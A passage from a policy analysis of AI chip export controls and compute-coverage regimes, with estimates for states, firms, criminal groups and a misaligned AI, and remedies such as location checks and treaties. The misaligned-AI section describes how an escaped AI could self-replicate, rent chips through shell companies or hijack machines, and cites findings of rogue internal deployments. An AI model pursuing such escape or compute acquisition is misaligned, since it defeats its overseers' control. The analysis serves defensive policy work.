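If the share left uncovered stays the same, the uncovered remainder grows with the world's stock of computing power, which Emberson found to have increased 3.3-fold a year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. Relative to that need, the remainder therefore grows about tenfold a year. To keep an actor equally short of computing power, a regime that left 5% uncovered one year could leave only 0.5% uncovered the next.

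That is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design that modern language models use, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress.

By contrast, an actor trying to keep up with the leaders needs more compute each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's use grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so if the uncovered share of that stock stays constant, it meets less of a rival's needs each year. The same rules can therefore become more effective against a state even as they become less effective against a criminal group.

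### Four actors

The amounts below are in H100-equivalents for the end of 2026. For every actor except the state, the amount within reach assumes that 5% of the world's stock is uncovered. For the state, it is an estimate of the chips China has and those it rents.

| Actor | Need | Within reach | Does denial succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's leading laboratories | About 7 million to match OpenAI | About 3.8 million | Yes against matching the leader; no against training capable models |
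| A single firm | 10,000 to 100,000 for a frontier model | 25,000 (u = 1%) | Uncertain |
| A criminal group | 16 or fewer to run a finished model | 25 (u = 0.001%) | No |
| A misaligned AI | A few for one copy; no agreed figure for many | 25 or more, plus hijacked chips | No for one copy; uncertain for growth |

#### A state's leading laboratories

Epoch AI expected the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026, which would take OpenAI to roughly 7 million H100-equivalents. China has about 2.8 million, and Chinese companies could rent about 1.03 million more abroad. A state can direct the chips on its territory, so its u is close to 100% for most of this total. But the combined 3.8 million would be little more than half of OpenAI's projected total, and Chinese companies also need these chips to serve customers.

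The margin is smaller if China's stock is closer to the 5 million that customs data imply. With the rentals, that would make 6 million, or 86% of OpenAI's projected total. Beijing would have to give nearly all of it to one laboratory, leaving very little for everyone else.

If the aim is to keep a state from training capable models at all, denial has already failed. The 3.8 million are about 37 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with 1 million could do dozens of training runs at once, each on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

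#### A single firm

A firm's need depends on how close to the frontier it wants to be. Barnett's range for training a frontier model is 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Older models took much less. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. On H100s at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, that takes

4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 1,200 chips.

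If algorithms improved threefold each year, around 130 chips would be enough for the same capability after two years. That covers only the final training run, though, and Epoch AI found that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments. If a firm's experiments took four times as much computing power as its final run, it would need about 6,000 chips to experiment and repeat DeepSeek-R1's original run, rather than 1,200 for the run alone.

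With access to 25,000 H100-equivalents, a well-funded firm could comfortably train a model of that kind and might manage a frontier one. Whether controls would prevent the firm from training a frontier model is uncertain, because the outcome depends on small changes in the uncovered share, u. If u were 0.1%, the firm would get 2,500 H100-equivalents, too few for a frontier model but still enough for DeepSeek-R1's final run.

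#### A criminal group

A criminal group can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers inside it. Epoch AI describes such models as not too far behind the best in quality. The group then needs only enough chips to run it. Sixteen H100s, the limit in the draft agreement, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

If 5% of 50 million chips were uncovered, a group able to obtain only one in every 100,000 uncovered chips would still get 25. Keeping it below 16 would require coverage above 96.8%, which is far more than any existing regime achieves. If the group were as capable as the Texas ring, and could obtain nearly 1% of uncovered chips (u), coverage would have to exceed 99.997%.

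Even these figures overstate the rules' coverage, because N counts only AI accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave ordinary graphics cards and processors out of their analysis, and say further research is needed to establish whether they could be used to break an agreement. For an actor who needs very little compute, those chips may matter more than any in a data centre.

### Partial denial and Chinese developers

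Chinese AI developers have had restricted access to chips since 2022, so their progress is the best available evidence of how an actor fares when it gets only some of the chips it needs.

The Business Times reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, expects the interval between its major models to double from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. If every release brought the same improvement and its rivals kept their pace, Moonshot would fall another six months behind each year. But a longer interval might produce a larger improvement. The estimate comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter and assumes a complete cut-off, whereas the November 2026 rule allows licences and does not restrict small rentals.

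Z.AI, a rival, has already missed its planned November 2026 release of its GLM-5.5 model. One of the same newspaper's sources said the new US restrictions could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The source also blamed American developers' safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, so chips explain only part of the delay. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

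A shortage of compute also encourages developers to use it more efficiently. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters.

The gap between physical sites is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to examine one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee, and expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

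A gap of 7% against 100% is about fourteenfold. If computing power were the only difference between the two sides, and algorithms improved threefold a year, better algorithms would take nearly two and a half years to close the gap. Yet the models are much closer than that. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months, and attributes it to a combination of export controls, China's still-maturing chips and the distillation crackdown.

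The fourteenfold figure overstates how short of chips Chinese developers are, because it compares only one building from each country's industry. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, distil other models and learn from published research. The evidence suggests that partial denial has delayed them by months rather than years, and has not kept them from building capable models. Cutting off overseas rentals would be harder on them than any restriction so far, and the effects will not be visible until well into 2027.

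### A misaligned AI acting on its own

An AI system that escapes its developer's control and looks for chips to run on is a less familiar case, and there is less evidence about it. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, set out a threat model describing how this might lead to harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on METR's work, defines autonomous replication as an AI system's ability to copy itself, spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles without human help. According to the survey, shutting down servers would no longer stop a system that could do this reliably.

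Later work has made the idea less hypothetical. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that current systems can replicate on one or a few chips in tests, but adds that running the most capable models may take specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. This caveat matters for R because a single copy could need a handful of chips for a small model and a whole rack or more for a leading one.

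#### Why rules about headquarters miss it

An AI system has no headquarters or parent company. If one used a small Canadian company's name to pay for 500 or even 5,000 H100s at a data centre in Norway, the November 2026 rule would not apply. Under a Chinese company's name, 500 would still be below the threshold.

Lack of money would not necessarily stop a rogue AI either. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that an unleashed AI could copy the methods of rogue states, and cites North Korea's theft of billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency. At November's prices, $1 billion would rent 100,000 H100-equivalents for almost five months. A new customer spending that much would attract questions, but one spending a few million dollars to rent 1,000 might not.

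An identity check like India's could help if it were thorough enough to show that no real business was behind the account, and if an official had a reason to read the records.

#### Hijacked chips in covered countries

An AI system could also take over someone else's machines instead of renting chips. The records would then name the legitimate user. Strictly, these chips are uncovered during the hijacking, because no authority knows who is using them, but an assessor who works from laws and customer records will count them as covered.

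The test needs another term to allow for this. If h is the share of apparently covered computing power that the system could hijack, the amount within its reach is

s × u × N + (1 − s) × h × N.

With N at 50 million, s at 5%, u at 1% and h at 0.01%, the uncovered chips contribute 25,000 and the hijacked ones 4,750. Raising coverage to 100% would remove the 25,000 but leave 5,000 hijacked chips. If a system needed 1,000 chips, full coverage on paper would stop it only if h were below 0.002%, or one chip in 50,000. Nobody has a good estimate of h, and 0.01% is only an illustration.

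The closest evidence comes from inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It found that AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning copies that run on a company's machines without its permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive to training, which rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they can find.

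These companies do most of their computing on chips that export rules are not meant to keep from them. A rogue deployment that went unnoticed on 0.1% of OpenAI's end-2025 computing power would have about 1,700 H100-equivalents, more than DeepSeek-R1's final training run used. METR's finding concerns small deployments, so this is a high-end case rather than a prediction. Still, it means that anyone assessing this threat should look at data-centre security in Virginia and Tennessee before export licences for Malaysia.

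#### Stopping a system that has spread

Governments have worse options once a system is running in many places. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, considers three measures the United States might take quickly and alone: damaging electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue system.

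Vermeer finds none of the three options reliable. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong electromagnetic pulses might take about 150 nuclear detonations. Other nuclear powers could mistake these for an attack, and ordinary buildings might protect the computers anyway. An internet shutdown would cripple essential services and probably be incomplete. The hunting tools are speculative and could themselves escape control. Vermeer concludes that prevention and planning before a crisis matter most.

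The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to individual data centres. Coverage makes these measures possible, and they work only while officials know which data centres to cut off. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing senior American security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. Coverage requires an authority to be able both to stop any user and to tell which user is the AI, and in this case identifying the AI is the more urgent need.

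### Cost, growth, traces and time

Defenders of partial coverage can accept all of this and still argue that a regime can be useful without denying an actor all computing power. It may make computing power more expensive, slow the actor's growth, force it to leave traces or give others more time to respond. The value of each effect depends on the actor.

Higher prices matter most to firms. If going through intermediaries doubled the price, 10,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days would cost about $138 million instead of $69 million, enough to change a start-up's plans. A state can subsidise the difference, and an AI on hijacked chips pays nothing. For a criminal group using 16 H100-equivalents over the same period, the bill would rise from $110,000 to $220,000, which would deter some groups but not a profitable one.

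Slower growth is the strongest reply when the actor is in a race, as with a state's laboratories or firms like Moonshot, whose position depends on how fast their rivals move. It does little against a criminal group that already has the few chips it wants. It cannot stop a misaligned AI from making its first copy, but it may limit the damage, because, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues, a loss of control is more severe when the system has more computing power. A system confined to 100 chips would presumably be far less dangerous than one with 100,000.

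That protection weakens as hardware improves. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6, while raw computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. A limit in H100-equivalents that allowed 1,000 agents in one year might therefore allow nearly 1,800 in the next.

Whether an actor leaves traces depends mainly on the size of its site. Satellites can usually find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those of a hotel or supermarket. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts from images and missed all four below it. The sample was small,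 and intelligence agencies may do better.

The number of places to search also rises steeply as sites get smaller. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Traces are therefore a weak obstacle for a criminal group but a real one for a state that wants a large secret site, though Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a careful builder could hide one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A firm or an AI that rents capacity leaves its traces in the provider's records, which satellite images do not show.

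The delay from limiting an unauthorised actor's access to chips can be estimated roughly. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, halving the number of chips the actor can get delays it by about seven and a half months. If the stock of chips outside the rules also grows 3.3-fold a year, the delay is under four months. Cutting the actor's supply to a tenth would delay it by about two years in the first case and one year in the second.

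A year's delay helps a good deal against a state if the other side uses it to stay ahead or to negotiate. It helps less against a firm that can catch up by copying, and hardly at all against a criminal group whose model is already available to download. Against a misaligned AI, delay helps before the system escapes, while the developer can still improve its security and governments can agree on whom to call and which data centres to cut off. After an escape, delay helps whichever side is better prepared.

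## What would widen coverage and what it would cost

A government that gains a year can use it to bring more chips under some authority's control. Six kinds of measure are available, and each closes a different gap in coverage.

| Remedy | Gap it would close | Who must agree | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Diversion | US Congress, or the chip makers | Bill due to join the annual defence bill; Nvidia will require its own tool of some customers |
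| Registry of large holdings | Chips with no known owner; resale | Each government whose chips it lists | Proposals only |
| Identity checks through contracts and licences | Unknown tenants of foreign cloud companies | Seller and buyer, or licensing authority and buyer | Nvidia reportedly demands customer lists |
| Duties that follow operators abroad | American-run sites in lightly regulated countries | The operator's home state | No general duty in force |
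| Shared rules among producers | China's own supply; exports through other producers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | Partly aligned; a US bill would set a deadline |
| Treaty with monitored sites | Nearly all, including installed and Chinese-made chips | At least the United States and China | Researchers' drafts |

### Location checks

Officials who approve a sale usually don't learn if the chips are later moved. In a ping-based location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. A smuggler can only slow the reply, which raises that maximum. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is no more than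 500 kilometres from it, so it cannot be in mainland China.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges that software alone could verify chips' locations soon and fairly cheaply. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warns that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention.

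According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not Johor Bahru from Singapore. A well-resourced smuggler might also make a chip appear to be in a permitted location, for instance by extracting its key and using another machine to answer the location checks. A chip that stops responding may be in China, under repair or disconnected, so someone still has to visit the site.

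The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require checks on exported AI chips, but its value depends on which kind the department chooses. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept site audits, certificates from American-headquartered companies or pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones. This is a weakness because smugglers in the New York case allegedly showed inspectors thousands of dummy servers. Rehman also objects to the one-year deadline, although Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* allows about a year for even the quickest methods.

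The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but the company's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), although Foster has nothing in writing.

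The bill's prospects improved on 3 December, when Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

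Nvidia announced on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies where chips are. It gave no start date for the requirement. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips. If all were B200s, they would amount to about 230,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the world's stock. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips.

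To estimate the effect, suppose smugglers would otherwise take 3.3% of each year's new computing power, the share Epoch AI estimated for the stock at the end of 2025. Suppose also that 80% of exported chips carry a working check and that the check deters half of the attempts to divert those chips. The diverted share falls to

3.3% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 2.0%.

Of the 33 million H100-equivalents added in 2026, that would have kept about 440,000 out of China, or 16% of the 2.8 million estimated to be there. If the checks deterred only a tenth of attempts, the figure would be 87,000. Nobody has measured the deterrent effect. The checks would not affect a criminal group that rents chips in a country where the chips are legally located, since a ping does not identify the user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might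 be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

### A registry of large holdings

A ping is useful only if someone knows where the chip should be. CSET therefore recommends making one body responsible for each chip's intended location, even after the chip changes owners several times. A registry would do this by requiring anyone with more than a set amount of computing power to report serial numbers, sites and sales.

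A registry would help most with the chips that researchers cannot trace, which hold about 22% of the world's computing power in Epoch AI's data. A registry could also follow chips into the second-hand market if its threshold were low enough. If the cloud company in the earlier example sold its 20,000 old A100s in lots of 500, each lot would equal about 160 H100s. None of the 40 buyers would have to register under a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents. All of them would under a threshold of 100, though the registry would still miss any who broke the law.

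The United States could start a registry of data centre sites and chip owners with a survey under the Defense Production Act, but no government is known to be building a public or shared one. A complete list would be valuable to spies and saboteurs, so companies would want strong guarantees of secrecy. The registry would show who owns the chips but not who rents them.

### Identity checks through contracts and licences

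Nvidia can demand information about cloud companies' customers without waiting for new laws. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia now wants each cloud company to list its customers and their capacity needs before it allocates chips. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) cites a report that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

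These conditions can be much looser than the law. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. If revenue were proportional to the number of chips, a company with 100,000 H100s could meet that condition while renting about 49,000 to Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule requires a licence at about 760 H100s. Nvidia has since said it will apply that rule worldwide.

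Contracts work while buyers are competing for scarce chips, but will work less well once supply catches up or a rival sells chips without checking buyers. Nvidia also earns money from the companies it checks, and it has not published its requirements, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly it applies them.

Licence conditions put the government in charge instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security already uses them for the Gulf and for H200 sales to China. The Bureau could require every operator that needs a licence in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil to identify all its large tenants, not only Chinese ones. That would also help against criminal groups, but it would not cover the exempt companies with an American parent.

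### Duties that follow operators abroad

Companies with American parents are the easiest for the US government to reach by another route. Under the nationality principle, an American law could require them to identify every customer who rents more than a set amount of computing power, whether the data centre is in Virginia or Johor, much as US financial sanctions already apply to them abroad. Only Congress would have to agree to the law, though a host country might forbid its data centres to give records to a foreign government.

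The effect can be estimated for a regime aimed at criminal groups. Assume that:

- 60% of the world's AI computing power is uncovered at the start.
- Companies rent out 45% of computing power everywhere, matching Epoch AI's 9 million of 20 million H100-equivalents.
- All of this rented power is uncovered at present.
- The checks identify half of the tenants in time, as in the earlier example of an identity law.

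Using the earlier shares (72% of computing power in the United States, and American companies operating 56% of the 18% in countries other than China), the reductions are

0.72 × 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 16 percentage points at home, and

0.18 × 0.56 × 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 2 percentage points abroad.

The uncovered share would fall from 60% to about 42%, almost entirely because of the domestic part. The missing American identity duty is therefore the first gap to consider for keeping criminal groups from renting chips. The foreign part accounts for only 2 points of the reduction, but it matters more than that if customers refused in Virginia would otherwise rent from the same company in Malaysia.

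### Shared rules among producing countries

The MATCH Act, one of the three bills headed for the defence bill, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the servicing provision from a ban to a requirement that companies get American permission to service restricted tools in China.

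Few governments have to agree, but the cost falls unevenly. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government is being asked to give up a good deal of business for a policy Washington designed.

Producers could also use their control over chip supply to spread customer checks. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and keep access to civilian nuclear technology. A similar deal for chips would give a country easier access if its data centres identified their tenants. The offer would appeal less to a country that could buy from Huawei instead.

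### A treaty with monitored sites

A treaty could bring China's own chips under shared supervision, which export rules and contracts cannot do. Under a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, members would move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites under international monitoring. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ could go ahead under supervision.

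The limits on hardware and training fit together. Sixteen H100s at 40% of peak speed would take

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the ban. They would reach 10²² operations in 18 days, so a small hidden cluster could still escape the supervised range. The ban itself is strict. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as it allows.

Finding the chips would be the hardest part. If inspectors missed 1% of 50 million H100-equivalents, those 500,000 would be enough for more than 31,000 clusters of 16. Ansari finds that the technical tools a treaty needs most, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, are the least mature. Ansari argues that, as in nuclear inspections, equipment need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence.

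No government has adopted the draft. Barnett and Scher suggest first building an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt dangerous AI development, without yet deciding to use it. That might attract governments that reject a halt now. But a working off switch would need most of the same inspections. At the November summit, President Trump also opposed global regulation of AI.

### Objections and replies

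Governments that buy chips object to rules they did not write. In January 2025 the European Commission complained that the AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports to some EU members but not others. Fears of protectionism have some basis. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia promises "first and best access" to customers in the United States and allied countries. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the November rule risked "vilifying an entire region" and delaying customers who had already passed checks. Letting the host country keep the records and respond to requests from abroad would partly address these objections. This would respect the country's authority, but coverage would depend on how quickly it replied.

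Chip makers worry about lost sales. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies that location checks would let the government approve more exports, because it would no longer have to choose between broad bans and widespread smuggling. This is plausible for Malaysia, but the checks would not increase sales to China. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would cut those sales further by barring Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

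A related worry is that customers who are refused chips will turn to Chinese suppliers. FDD Action (2026) quotes the former US official Chris McGuire, who estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. The first figure matches the speeds of Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950, which are roughly 2.5 and 0.5 times that of an H100. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, add that allowing H200 sales did not appear to weaken China's push for its own chips. The worry is stronger for buyers outside China after about 2028, if Huawei has chips to spare. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented", but that is more a reason to combine remedies than to drop any of them.

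Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a way into the chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. That addresses the fear of remote shutdown, but any added software can still have flaws. The privacy objection applies more to identity checks, which reveal more about customers than location pings do. To limit this, providers could count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning near a threshold, without looking at data or code, an approach Ansari attributes to Egan and Heim.

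An authority that can identify and disconnect every large user could also turn that power on political opponents or commercial rivals. Sastry and colleagues warned of this in 2024 and recommended leaving small-scale computing unregulated. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is in tension with that advice, since it would bring many university laboratories under inspection. But by Barnett and Scher's ratings, avoiding strict rules would not avoid the risk of locking in something like a lasting global dictatorship. They rate that risk as medium under their preferred halt, medium under light regulation and high under an American national project.

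China objects to the three bills and has threatened to retaliate. In July 2026 Beijing denounced them as a danger to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and in November it warned of countermeasures. It has shown that it can disrupt chip supply. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export licence requirements for rare earths, which chipmaking equipment needs, then suspended them in a trade truce. Retaliation would also hurt Chinese exporters. Beijing's clearest grievance is against the bans on chips and tools. It would find it harder to object to identity checks on tenants of every nationality, because it requires cloud customers in China to give their real names.

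### The incentive to stay outside

Each country that joins a regime makes staying out more profitable for the rest. Suppose customers who want to avoid identity checks spend $1 billion a year, spread evenly over ten countries that have none, so that operators in each country earn $100 million. If five countries join and their customers move to the other five, operators in each remaining country earn $200 million. Operators in the last country outside would earn the whole $1 billion, or $500 million if half the customers had given up by then. Persuading the tenth country to join could therefore cost far more than persuading the first.

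Tax havens faced the same incentive. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 countries pressed havens to sign treaties on exchanging bank information. Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman's *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014) found that tax evaders mostly moved their deposits to havens without a treaty instead of bringing them home. Progress came with a penalty for staying out and a standard that nearly everyone adopted. A 2010 American law threatened to withhold 30% of certain US payments to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and about 100 jurisdictions later began exchanging account data automatically. The EU Tax Observatory estimated in 2023 that offshore evasion had fallen by about two-thirds in less than ten years. The United States never joined the automatic exchange, just as it has no general domestic requirement to identify cloud customers.

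Compute rules have one advantage over tax rules. A tax haven needs little more than a law and some banks, whereas a country that rents out computing power needs a steady supply of chips from a handful of producers. Those producers could refuse to sell to countries outside the rules, and the chips those countries already have would wear out or fall behind within several years. The threat is weaker if Huawei can supply those countries instead.

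Partial enforcement achieves less for compute than for tax. A tax authority that stops two-thirds of evasion recovers much of its revenue, but if compute rules stopped the same share, a criminal group would need only 16 H100s from the remaining third. Officials also get a second chance to find money hidden abroad, because its owner must bring it back to spend it at home, whereas a data-centre tenant can copy out a finished model in hours and close the account.
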